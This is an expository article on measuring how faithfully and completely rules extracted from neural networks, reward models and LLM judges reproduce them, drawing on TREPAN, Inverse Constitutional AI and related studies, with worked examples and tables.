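# Measuring fidelity and completeness of rules extracted from learned models

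## What is extracted, and what it is compared with

Rule extraction means constructing a short set of explicit rules that reproduces a trained model's decisions. Researchers first developed it for neural networks, which store what they learn from examples as numerical weights that nobody can read directly. In the 2020s they applied it to reward models, whose scores steer chatbot training towards answers that people like. The extracted rules nearly always only approximate the model, so anyone relying on them needs to know how often they match it (their fidelity) and how much of the predictable pattern in its choices they capture (their completeness).

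### Preference pairs and reward models

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks the preferred one. Suppose a user writes that they are nervous about a job interview on Thursday. Response A lists four things to do before then, and response B asks what the job is and what worries them most. An annotator picks A, and the dataset then contains the prompt, both responses and the letter A.

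Preference data records which option an annotator chose but not why, as *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) points out. The annotator may have liked the directness, the list format or the length. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Any human observer would guess that class sizes mattered and that alphabetical order did not. The standard statistical model of preference has no such common sense built in, so it treats every difference between the two options as an equally plausible cause.

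That standard model is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to build a reward model on it. Developers take an existing language model and attach a small extra layer, so that it outputs one number, a score, for a whole response. Write s(A) and s(B) for the two scores. The probability that A beats B is then

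P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and A wins with probability 0.73. A difference of 3.0 would give 0.95. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the probability, because only the difference enters the formula.

For each pair, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the annotator chose. If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset. Developers can then use the reward model to score responses that no annotator has seen, and train a language model to produce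 high-scoring ones. This training passes on to the language model whatever regularities the reward model learned from the labels, wanted or unwanted.

For most of the measurements that follow, the reward model's verdict on a pair is the response with the higher score. This discards the margin, so a win at 0.51 counts the same as a win at 0.99. The scores themselves also explain little, because comparing them shows which response the model ranks higher but not which features of the text produced the gap, as He, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *RewardExplainer*.

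### One preference, written three ways

The explicit product of extraction, the rule set, can take several forms. A real regularity makes a convenient example. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human preferences between chatbot responses, and found that annotators lean towards direct advice over clarifying questions. A response with this feature wins about 7 percentage points more often, with length held constant. Here is the same preference in three notations (the weight is invented for illustration):

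- As a branch of a decision tree: if one response gives direct advice and the other asks a clarifying question, choose the one with the advice; otherwise go on to the next test.
- As a weighted feature: directness, +0.3. Add 0.3 to the score difference if only A gives direct advice, and subtract 0.3 if only B does.
- As a principle in plain language: "Select the response that gives direct advice rather than asking clarifying questions."

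The branch, the weight and the principle mean different things, though they look equivalent. The branch decides every pair that reaches it. The weight only changes the probabilities. On its own, it raises A's probability of winning from 0.50 to 0.57, but if B has the advantage on another feature with a weight of 0.8, the sum is −0.5 and B wins with probability 0.62. The principle has no strength or rank, so it doesn't specify what should happen when it conflicts with another principle.

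All three forms are in use. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, learned reward functions in tree form from preference labels and found them broadly competitive with neural networks, even on high-dimensional tasks. Movva and colleagues produce weighted features. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, introduced a method that produces a set of principles, called a constitution. The older literature also uses decision lists and decision tables, but Sabbatini and Calegari (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Symbolic Knowledge Extracted from Machine Learning Black Boxes*, observe that lists, trees and tables can all be converted into an equivalent list of rules without any loss in prediction. A constitution can't be converted this way until somebody decides how its principles combine.

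### The executor, and three sets of verdicts

In Clifford and colleagues' scheme, a language model proposes principles, and an annotation step then records for every pair whether each principle favours A, favours B or does not apply. The executor, their term for whatever combines the principles, makes a decision from these annotations or from the text of the principles alone.

In the nervous interviewee example, suppose the constitution has three principles. Directness favours A, while brevity and warmth favour B. A majority vote picks B. A priority vote, in which the applicable principle with the best record on past data decides alone, picks A if directness has that record. A language model prompted with the principles could pick either, for reasons nobody wrote down. The verdict therefore depends on both the rule set and the executor, so any score for "the constitution" is a score for the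 pair.

Trees and weighted features still leave some discretion, because someone or something has to read a response and decide whether it "gives direct advice". The next step, following the branches or adding up the weights, leaves none.

Each preference pair has three verdicts to compare: the annotator's, the learned model's, and the one the rule set gives through its executor. Any one of these can differ from the other two. If the annotator chose A but the reward model scores B higher, rules that yield B faithfully reproduce the model's verdict but not the annotator's, and rules that yield A do the reverse. A figure for "agreement" therefore means little unless it is clear whether the rules were compared with the model or with the annotators.

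### Extraction from the model, extraction from the data

Some methods work on the trained model. He and colleagues have a second language model, the explainer, propose behaviours that might account for the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses. They test each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible, and then scoring both again with the reward model. A proposal passes if the first score rises and the second falls. They then train the explainer on proposals that passed, contrasted with others that failed. Each explanation concerns a single pair of responses, so finding general patterns requires a further step of filtering and grouping.

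Other methods do not use a reward model. Movva and colleagues convert each response to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, take the difference between the two lists, and feed it to a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses its input using a few active features. Theirs has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and an ordinary regression estimates how strongly the feature predicts the human label. *AutoRule* (2025) uses a reasoning model to write justifications for the recorded preferences, extract rules from each justification separately, and merge the duplicates.

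Whether rules are extracted from a trained model or a dataset affects what can later be measured. Researchers can test a trained model on as many new queries as they like, including ones designed to separate two rival rules. A dataset is fixed, its labels contain errors and disagreements, and it may lack the comparisons needed to detect a preference. For example, Movva and colleagues point out that if the two responses in every pair are either both secular or both traditional in their values, the data cannot show a preference between the two. Rules extracted from that data will not cover this preference. A reward model trained on the same data will still give one response a higher score when a pair contains one of each, for reasons that the labels never constrained.

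Rules extracted directly from data have no model to be faithful to. Fidelity applies to them only once someone trains a reward model on the same pairs and compares the rules with it.

### From robot arms to reward models

*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988 and reports a burst of work in the 1990s. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the field's terms for three kinds of method. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and studies only its inputs and outputs, a decompositional method derives rules for each unit inside the network and chains them together, and an eclectic method mixes the two. The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*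 (Craven and Shavlik, 1995), which grows a decision tree by querying a network as an oracle.

A set of rules can be incomplete even if each rule matches the network perfectly wherever it applies, as an experiment in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) shows. Thrun trained a network to model a robot arm with five joints, and wanted rules for telling safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. His method could prove that a rule held for the network throughout the region it described. One rule, which covered 17.1% of all possible positions, said that a position is safe if joint 2 is at most 90.5° and joint 3 is at most 27.3°. Eleven rules were enough, on average, to cover half the space. Later rules covered ever smaller regions along the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, and after 10,000 rules 15.6% of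 the space was still uncovered. Thrun wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description", and doubted that compact and accurate rules would exist for every network.

Interest in rule extraction then faded, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest this may have been because interest in neural networks faded too. It returned with deep learning, and reward models became a new source of rules to extract. Their inputs are harder to write rules about than Thrun's. A robot position comes as five named angles that can go straight into an if-then rule, whereas a paragraph of advice has no named features until somebody defines some. Language models largely removed that obstacle, since they can propose features in plain words and then check a text for them. The stakes are also different, because the standards inside a reward model end up in systems that a great many people use.

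### What people want the rules for

The most modest use is description. Movva and colleagues compared seven datasets and found, for instance, that Reddit users reward jokes and informality, while annotators in two other datasets mark them down. Developers who mix such datasets may unknowingly train on contradictory signals.

Describing the preferences a model has learned, or could learn from its data, becomes a form of audit when it reveals something unwelcome. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 points, and that the votes against refusals often favour toxic content. Such findings can guide corrections: relabelling the harmful examples produced a 37% gain on a safety benchmark without reducing general performance. A method from He and colleagues corrects the reward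 model itself. It takes responses that people rejected, adds a superficial feature that the model has been rewarding, and trains the model to still rank those responses lower. Wojtowicz and colleagues let the people whose preferences are being modelled make the corrections. Participants see the model's inferences in words and can edit them, and the edits could further improve predictions of choices the model had not seen.

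The most demanding use of extracted rules is as a specification that replaces their source. *AutoRule*, for example, turns its merged rules into a reward for training a language model. If the rules in a specification miss a third of the pattern, training no longer rewards that third. An auditor can still use such an incomplete rule set, since one true and alarming rule is enough to act on.

How good a rule set has to be therefore depends on its use, and so does the measurement that matters most. The names of the measurements vary in the literature. Sabbatini and Calegari, like El Mekkaoui and colleagues, use "completeness" for the share of inputs that the rules cover, and Movva and colleagues use "fidelity" for how well a verbal description fits a feature. With one meaning per name, the quantities are these:

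- Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rule set and the learned model give the same verdict.
- Accuracy is the share of cases on which the rule set gives the verdict that people gave.
- Coverage is the share of cases to which a rule, or a rule set, applies at all.
- Completeness is the share of the predictable signal that the rules capture, on a scale that runs from a naive baseline, such as a coin toss, to the best available predictor.
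- The residual is the cases, or the part of the signal, that the rule set fails to reproduce.
- The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, given that people disagree with one another and with themselves.
- Complexity is the size of the rule set, usually the number of rules and of conditions within them.
- Loss under distribution shift is the drop in agreement when the rules meet cases unlike those on which somebody measured them.
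- Causal agreement is the extent to which changing a feature that a rule names changes the model's score in the way the rule predicts.

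## Agreement with the model and agreement with people

Fidelity and accuracy differ only in whose verdicts the rules have to match. Take a test set of N cases. For each case x, write R(x) for the rule set's verdict, M(x) for the learned model's and H(x) for the one people gave. Then

fidelity = (number of cases with R(x) = M(x)) / N

accuracy = (number of cases with R(x) = H(x)) / N.

The model also has an accuracy of its own, the share of cases with M(x) = H(x).

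Both measures are among the four criteria that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed in their 1995 survey. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, describes the other two, consistency and comprehensibility. Consistency means that rules extracted in different training sessions classify the test cases alike. High fidelity doesn't guarantee this. Two rule sets that each match the same reward model on 85% of pairs can disagree with each other on 30% if they differ from the model on different pairs. Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by the rules' complexity, though readability involves more than that.

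A fidelity figure also depends on the cases tested. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes empirical fidelity, which is agreement on a finite set of cases, from functional equivalence, which is agreement on every possible input. A computer can check the equivalence of two decision trees fairly quickly by inspecting their leaves. Nobody has a comparable check for a reward model that scores arbitrary text, so fidelity to such a model is always empirical.

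The name of a measure is a poor guide to whether a paper compared its rules with the model or with people. Clifford and colleagues report "reconstruction accuracy", which is accuracy because it counts matches with the recorded human choice. *AutoRule* reports the "agreement" of single rules, which also means matching the label, but only on pairs where the rule favours one response. A language model generated the preferences in one of *AutoRule*'s two datasets, so matching those labels is closer to fidelity to that language model than to agreement with people. He and colleagues report "Preference Prediction Accuracy", which is fidelity because it counts a prediction as correct if it picks the response that the reward model scored higher.

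### How far fidelity determines accuracy

Suppose a reward model matches people on 75% of preference pairs, and rules extracted from it match the model on 85%. How often do the rules match people?

Take 400 pairs. The model is right on 300 of them and wrong on 100, where "right" just means that it matches the label. The rules depart from the model on 60. A pair has only two possible verdicts, so a departure where the model was right creates an error, and a departure where the model was wrong removes one. The answer depends on where the 60 departures fall:

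| Where the rules depart from the model | Pairs on which the rules match people | Accuracy of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 where the model is right | 300 − 60 = 240 | 60% |
| 45 where it is right, 15 where it is wrong | 300 − 45 + 15 = 270 | 67.5% |
| All 60 where the model is wrong | 300 + 60 = 360 | 90% |

The middle row assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, so the rules disagree with the model equally often whether it is right or wrong. This gives 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.675. Multiplying 75% by 85% gives 63.75%, which is too low because it leaves out the pairs where the rules correct the model's mistakes by disagreeing with it.

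If the model's accuracy is a and the fidelity is f, the accuracy of the rules lies between |a + f − 1| and 1 − |a − f|. The two accuracies bound the fidelity in the same way. If a reward model has 75% accuracy and a rule set has 65%, the two could agree on anything from 40% to 90% of pairs, so similar accuracy is weak evidence that the rules describe the model.

### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

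Zhou pointed out that extracted rules cannot be both faithful and accurate on a case that the model gets wrong. Copying the model's prediction lowers their accuracy, while giving the correct answer lowers their fidelity. At 100% fidelity, the rules have exactly the model's accuracy. Several researchers had already found extracted rules that were more accurate than the network they came from, and making those rules match the network perfectly would have made them less accurate.

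Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, extracted rules from two safety judges, which are language models that flag harmful content, and tested the rules on seven datasets. On OpenAIMod, a content-moderation dataset, the rules extracted from the judge LlamaGuard had a fidelity of only 0.57, yet they were 6 percentage points more accurate than LlamaGuard itself. Assuming the rules always gave one of the two verdicts, they disagreed with LlamaGuard on 43 of every 100 cases, correcting an error on about 24.5 and introducing a new one on about 18.5. The rules are therefore nearly useless as a description of LlamaGuard on this dataset, even though they filter content more accurately than it does.

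Zhou's solution is to choose the goal first. Zhou would drop fidelity from the criteria when the network is only a means to an accurate and readable system, and drop accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. In the second case, Zhou considers it undesirable for the rules to be more accurate than the network, because such rules can't show how the network works.

Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, agrees that there is no coherent halfway point, and extends the argument to agents, which act step by step in an environment. One example uses decision trees trained to imitate car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the policies on more than 99.9% of unseen cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Two newer papers on agents, *ReShap* (2026) and *ORCAID* (2026), report separately how closely the extracted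 rules match the agent's actions and how much reward the rules earn when they act in its place.

Whether a specification of values should aim for fidelity or accuracy depends on what happens to the reward model afterwards. If developers keep training with the reward model and publish the rules as an account of what it rewards, fidelity is the right target, because readers also need to know about the model's mistakes. If the rules will replace the reward model, accuracy is closer to the right target, because there is no reason to preserve the model's quirks.

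Zhou's formula for accuracy compares the rules with the "desired function", but nobody has that function for values. Developers have labels instead, which contain mistakes, disagreements, and choices that few people would defend as a standard, such as the LMArena votes for toxic answers over refusals. A rule set could gain accuracy by reproducing those votes. So accuracy is the better of the two measures for a specification, but only to the extent that people would stand by the labels.

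A developer can pursue the two goals one after the other. They could first extract rules, aiming for fidelity, and read them to find out what the model has learned, including what it has learned wrongly. They could then revise the rules and judge the result by accuracy. This avoids the compromise that Bewley objects to, because each version of the rules serves only one goal.

### TREPAN

TREPAN, the tree-growing method from 1995, is a clear case of extraction that aims for fidelity. It begins by discarding the true labels of the training examples and putting the network's verdicts in their place. It then grows a decision tree node by node, always expanding the node where the tree has the most fidelity to gain. Craven and Shavlik estimate this as

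reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the share of cases that arrive at node n and fidelity(n) is the tree's agreement with the network on those cases. A node that receives 40% of cases and has 90% fidelity gets a value of 0.04. A node that receives 10% of cases and has 50% fidelity gets 0.05, so TREPAN expands that one first.

Tree-learning algorithms use examples to choose the test at each node, but an ordinary one runs short of examples lower in the tree because every split divides the data. TREPAN can generate more. It draws random values for each feature, roughly as often as they occur in the training data, while respecting the tests that lead to the node. It then uses the network to label the generated examples. In the first experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples, real or generated, to choose each test. A test can take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold",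 so a single node can combine several conditions. TREPAN turns a node into a leaf once it is highly likely that nearly all the examples reaching it get the same label, and it stops growing the tree at a preset size.

Fidelity in those first experiments ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% over four problems. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, then ran a refined version on six, alongside C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the labelled data. All the figures are percentages on test cases:

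| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding regions in DNA | 94.1 | 90.4 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 74.6 | 83.2 | 96.0 |
| Stress in English words | 87.2 | 80.9 | 83.9 | 91.0 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| Telephone line faults | 65.3 | 60.7 | 63.3 | 89.3 |
| Party of members of Congress | 92.2 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 |

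The trees that TREPAN extracted were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all six problems, so extracting a tree from a network was worthwhile even for someone who only wanted a good tree. However, Craven deliberately chose problems on which networks do better than trees, so the advantage may not appear elsewhere. The two measures can also be far apart. In the telephone row, the trees matched their networks on 89.3% of cases, but the networks themselves were right on only 65.3%.

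Four of the problems have just two classes, and for these the table is enough to work out how often the tree was right when it disagreed with the network. If r is the tree's accuracy, the share of all cases on which the tree is right and the network is wrong is (1 − f + r − a) / 2. For protein coding this is (0.059 + 0.931 − 0.941) / 2 = 0.0245, or 42% of the disagreements, although the network was wrong on only 5.9% of cases. On the other three problems, the tree was right in 34% to 36% of disagreements, and the networks' error rates were between 8% and 16%. On all four problems, the disagreements fell on the network's mistakes at least twice as often as they would have by chance.

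This is probably because the network's mistakes and the tree's departures both concentrate on borderline cases, so assuming they are independent underestimates the rules' accuracy. If a third of the departures in the reward model example were corrections, the rules would be 70% accurate instead of 67.5%. It is an open question whether rules extracted from reward models behave like those from these small 1990s networks, but the answer is easy to calculate when all three figures are reported for two-way verdicts.

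### Agreement by default

A rule can have high fidelity and still describe the model poorly when one verdict is much more common than the other. If a filter allows 97% of requests and blocks 3%, the rule "allow everything" has 97% fidelity but contains no information about which requests the filter blocks.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement p with the agreement e that would arise by chance if the rules and the model gave their verdicts independently, each at its usual rate:

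κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

If the rules allow a share u of requests and the model allows a share v, the agreement expected by chance is e = uv + (1 − u)(1 − v). For the rule "allow everything", u is 1 and v is 0.97, so e is 0.97. The observed agreement is also 0.97, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

A better rule set, like the filter, blocks 3% of requests. For every three requests that the filter blocks, the rules block two of them and one that the filter allows. Fidelity rises only from 97% to 98%, but e is now 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418, and kappa is 0.66.

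*A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) compared five extraction methods on 15 datasets. On a dataset about whether credit card customers in Taiwan would default, RxREN produced a single rule that gave every customer the same verdict. Its fidelity was 92.5%. TREPAN also scored 92.5%, with three rules, and the best method needed 2,885 rules to reach 94.2%. Judged by fidelity alone, RxREN's single rule looks excellent for its size, but its kappa is 0.

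A worse rule set can even have higher raw agreement than a better one. Gajcin and colleagues tested their method without the step that checks whether each general concept follows from the specific ones it replaces. For LlamaGuard on OpenAIMod, fidelity rose from 0.56 to 0.73, but the F1 score, which is high only when the rules flag most of what the judge flags and little else, fell from 0.60 to 0.0. Without the check, the rules reproduced essentially none of the judge's flags, and they agreed with the judge more often only because the judge left most cases unflagged.

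Preference pairs avoid most of this trouble, provided that somebody has shuffled which response comes first. The model then prefers A on half the pairs, so v is 0.5, and e is 0.5 whatever the value of u. The formula reduces to

κ = (p − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2p − 1.

An 85% match corresponds to a kappa of 0.70, and a 75% match corresponds to a kappa of 0.50. If the errors are independent, the kappas multiply. In the reward model example, the product is 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35, which corresponds to a 67.5% match.

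Kappa corrects only for how often each verdict occurs. A crude rule such as "choose the longer response" might still do well on shuffled pairs, and accounting for that requires a stronger baseline, like those used to measure completeness.

### Comparing scores instead of verdicts

So far a match has been all or nothing. When the outputs are scores or probabilities, fidelity can also measure how far apart the rules and the model are. Bewley defines fidelity in a general form that covers both approaches, as 1 minus the average loss, where the loss is any measure of difference that ranges from 0 to 1. If the loss is 1 for different verdicts and 0 for identical ones, fidelity is the usual share of matches. If the loss is the squared difference between two probabilities, fidelity is a graded measure.

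Comparing verdicts and taking the squared difference between probabilities can give very different results for the same case. If the model gives response A a 51% chance of winning and the rules give it 49%, the verdicts differ, but the squared difference is only 0.0004. On another pair, the model might give A 99% and the rules 51%, which is a squared difference of 0.23 even though the verdicts match.

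For some models, only a graded measure makes sense. *ORCAID* extracts rules from agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as steering angle, so the rules' output would hardly ever match the agent's exactly. It therefore uses the mean squared error between the two.

Craven's thesis gives two examples of what the share of matching verdicts fails to measure. In the first, a network predicted daily changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A tree extracted from it matched its up-or-down verdict on only about 80% of days, and adding nodes barely raised that share. Yet simulated trading on the tree's predictions made almost the same profit over time as trading on the network's. Craven explains that most of the network's predictions were close to zero, and that the tree followed the large movements well but missed many of the small ones.

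The other network controlled lifts in a simulated building, and chose at each point whether a lift should stop or continue. A tree with just four internal nodes made the same choice about 90% of the time. The disagreements clustered where the network gave the two actions nearly equal values. When it gave one action a clearly higher value, the tree nearly always made the same choice. Craven suggested adding a third answer, "either", for the near-ties.

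The same check would suit a reward model. Sorting the disagreements by the size of the model's margin would separate rules that fail on close cases from rules that fail on clear ones. However, a disagreement with a small margin can still matter, because people may clearly prefer one of two options that the model scores almost equally. A graded measure of fidelity therefore relies on the model to determine how much each disagreement matters, as well as which option is better.

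Graded measures should compare the score gap between two responses to the same prompt, not the raw scores. Correlation ignores the scale of these gaps. If the rules double every gap, they correlate perfectly with the model and always give the same verdict, but a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2, and a 73% chance of winning becomes 88%. Graded measures also need rules that output numbers. Weighted features do this naturally, but a constitution does so only if its executor turns the principles' votes into a probability.

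Since each measure misses something, some researchers require several at once. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for simple rules that reproduce models trained to make predictions from tables of data, sets four conditions:

- The probabilities from the rule and the model must have a correlation of at least 0.85.
- The accuracy of the two must differ by no more than 3 percentage points.
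- Kappa between their verdicts must be at least 0.8.
- The rule must also pass an intervention test, which concerns how the model reaches its verdicts.

The kappa condition is meant to exclude rules that reach the right accuracy by getting different cases right. It would require a 90% match on balanced preference pairs, and a 98.8% match for the filter that allows 97% of requests, assuming the rules block as often as the filter does. The study averages its results over 49 datasets, so a rule can pass overall and still do badly on some of them.

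### Fidelity estimates for single rules

Rules with an overall fidelity of 88% may include some that match the model nearly always and others that match it hardly better than chance, so the overall figure doesn't show which verdicts to trust. In a decision tree, a simple estimate of each leaf's fidelity is the share of training cases there on which the model gave the leaf's verdict. These estimates tend to be too high because the algorithm chose its splits to fit those same cases.

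In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) extracted trees from neural networks on 25 two-class datasets and found that the estimates of fidelity were 6 percentage points too high on average. On the worst dataset, the estimates were 19 points too high, and actual fidelity was about 72%.

To remedy this, they set aside a third of the training data for calibration. To rate a new case, the method adds it to the calibration cases twice, once as if the model had predicted yes and once as if it had predicted no. Each time, it fits a rising curve that converts the tree's raw estimate into an observed frequency. The two results form the ends of a probability interval, and a wide interval indicates little evidence. This reduced the average gap between estimated and actual fidelity from 0.064 to 0.018. Overall fidelity barely changed, at 88.2% compared with 88.3%, even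 though the trees were trained on less data.

In one application, a network predicted whether a molecule would inhibit an enzyme that helps the body break down drugs. One extracted rule used only LogP, a measure of how the molecule dissolves, and predicted no inhibition when LogP was at most 1.2. Its fidelity interval was 0.961 to 1.0. Another rule, for molecules with a higher LogP and a certain proportion of one type of carbon atom, had an interval of 0.451 to 0.656, and Johansson and colleagues marked it "indecisive". An auditor could rely on the first rule as a description of the network and set the second aside, but could not have separated them using a single average for the whole tree.

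These intervals are for fidelity only. The network's predictions were correct for 76.4% of the molecules, so a rule can describe the network almost perfectly and still be wrong about the chemistry.

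## Rules in plain language and the system that applies them

A constitution's verdicts depend on both its text and the executor that applies it, so a good score doesn't show which of the two is responsible. The executor is usually a language model, which has biases even before it is given any principles.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) writes the score as J(p, x; r), where J is the judge, p the prompt, x the response and r the written criteria. An experimenter can hold the judge fixed and change or remove the constitution, or hold the constitution fixed and change how it is applied. Each of the main studies of extracted constitutions focuses on one of these designs.

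### From preference pairs to a constitution

In Constitutional AI, developers write principles and a language model uses them to produce training feedback. Inverse Constitutional AI, the method of Findeis and colleagues, starts from the feedback and searches for principles. Its objective is

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) over constitutions c, subject to |c| ≤ n.

Here p_o is the original preferences, p_M(c) is the preferences a language model M gives when prompted with constitution c, and n is the maximum number of principles. Agreement is the share of pairs on which both sets of preferences match, so it measures accuracy when the original preferences come from people and fidelity when they come from a reward model. Because the objective depends on M, the best constitution for one model may not be the best for another.

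The algorithm has five steps:

1. Generate. A language model sees one pair at a time, with the preferred response marked, and proposes short rules that might explain the choice. It does this under two prompts, one of which asks for rules that pick out bad responses, because a single prompt seldom yields enough variety.
2. Cluster. A second model encodes each rule's meaning as numbers, and a standard algorithm groups similar rules.
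3. Subsample. The method keeps one rule from each cluster, chosen at random.
4. Test. A language model applies each remaining rule to the training pairs and votes for one response or marks the rule as not relevant.
5. Filter. The method drops rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top few, usually five.

To reconstruct the labels, a language model then receives the finished constitution along with each pair and picks a response.

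The votes from the fourth step determine each rule's coverage c, the share of pairs on which it votes, and its accuracy a, the share of those votes that are correct. The fifth step ranks rules by a score proportional to c(2a − 1), which can place a broad, weak rule above a narrow, strong one. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, a rule favouring overly long responses had 96.9% coverage and 57.7% accuracy, for a net gain of 14.9 correct votes per 100 pairs. A rule favouring numbered lists was more accurate, at 71.6%, but covered only 17.7% of pairs, for a net gain of 7.6.

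The random choice in the third step can also discard good rules. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that many of the proposed principles fitted only the pair they came from. One favored the response that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. If such a rule is chosen to represent its cluster, the more general rules in that cluster are never tested.

### The judge without a constitution

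Findeis and colleagues tried the method on AlpacaEval, which has 648 pairs of outputs, each labelled by four people. They extracted constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 73% of the human labels when simply asked for the better output, but only 68% when given a constitution of five short sentences. GPT-4o's training had already given it much the same preferences as the annotators, and the constitution probably limited it to a few considerations.

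A constitution's score on ordinary preferences therefore means little by itself. To find out whether the principles carried any information, Findeis and colleagues flipped every label, so that the response people had rejected counted as preferred. The judge's own taste then worked against it. They also ran the experiment on a larger split, with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing. All the figures are percentages of matching labels:

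| Labels and size of test set | Judge | No constitution | With constitution | No constitution, verdicts inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 65 pairs | GPT-4o | 73 | 68 | 28 |
| Flipped, 65 pairs | GPT-4o | 27 | 66 | 72 |
| Flipped, 65 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36 | 39 | 67 |
| Flipped, 324 pairs | GPT-4o | 34 | 61 | 66 |
| Flipped, 324 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46 | 54 | 54 |

(For the larger split, the last column is 100 minus the figure without a constitution.)

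The constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement with the flipped labels from 27% to 66% on the small split and from 34% to 61% on the larger one. GPT-4o must have changed its verdict on at least 39% of the small test set, so it was certainly using the constitution. On the same set, constitutions that GPT-4o had written barely improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement.

The last column calls for caution, however, because reversing all of GPT-4o's ordinary verdicts matched 72% of the flipped labels, more than the extracted principles did. The single instruction "choose the worse response" might therefore do as well as a whole constitution. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few principles favouring bad answers may evoke an "opposite persona" in the judge, which then chooses bad answers even on pairs that no principle covers. The best constitution for the flipped labels included a preference for "incorrect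 or nonsensical logic", which clearly points the judge towards bad answers. A constitution can thus score well on flipped labels by reversing the judge's general preference, even if its individual principles are wrong.

Arbitrary preferences avoid this problem, because no persona likes cats, a certain colour and lemon ice cream. Findeis and colleagues planted three such rules in a synthetic dataset, with ten pairs for each rule. The constitutions raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement from 38% to 87%. For comparison, they built another dataset from rules that favour truthful, helpful and polite answers, where agreement fell from 100% to 92%. On a flipped version of that dataset, agreement rose from 0% to 84%. These tests are easy, because the ten pairs for each rule all answer much the same question and the rules were tested on the same pairs they were extracted from.

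Planted rules also let anyone compare the extracted text with the true rule. According to the paper, the planted colour rule was green over blue, yet the best constitution for that dataset favours blue. This constitution matched 29 of the 30 labels, which would be impossible if green had been the preferred colour in all ten colour pairs and the judge had followed the text. Most likely, the paper's description reverses the colours and the constitution is correct.

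### Constitutions that ought to fail

A judge might also do better with any constitution, perhaps because a list of rules makes it more careful. One way to check this is to replace the real constitution with one that should not work.

Findeis and colleagues skipped the testing and filtering steps and drew principles at random from the clustered proposals. On the flipped AlpacaEval labels, these principles gave 41% agreement, compared with 27% for no constitution and 66% for the full method. About a third of the full method's gain came from untested proposals, and two thirds from testing and filtering them. On the arbitrary preferences, random principles gave 52% agreement, close to chance.

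A harder test is to compare a constitution with one extracted from other people's preferences, which is just as polished. Using PRISM, Findeis and colleagues took two groups of people born in different regions and extracted a constitution from each group's choices. Agreement with group A's labels was 77% with its own constitution, 58% with no constitution and 50% with group B's. For group B, agreement was 61% with its own, 57% with none and 38% with group A's. The content of the constitutions clearly mattered. Group A's principles mostly favoured concise answers, while group B's often favoured detail. There were too few pairs to hold any back for testing, so the figures show how well the constitutions summarise these choices, not how well they would predict new ones.

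### One constitution, five executors

Clifford and colleagues used the other design, keeping the principles fixed and changing what combines them. Their "discoverer" model proposes the principles, and their "annotator" model records each principle's votes. They compared a language model as executor with four transparent procedures that take only the recorded votes as input.

The experiment used AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena with six language models, for 18 combinations. Each constitution had 30 principles. The selection procedure started with an empty list and repeatedly added the principle that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs. This favours principles that correct one another's mistakes.

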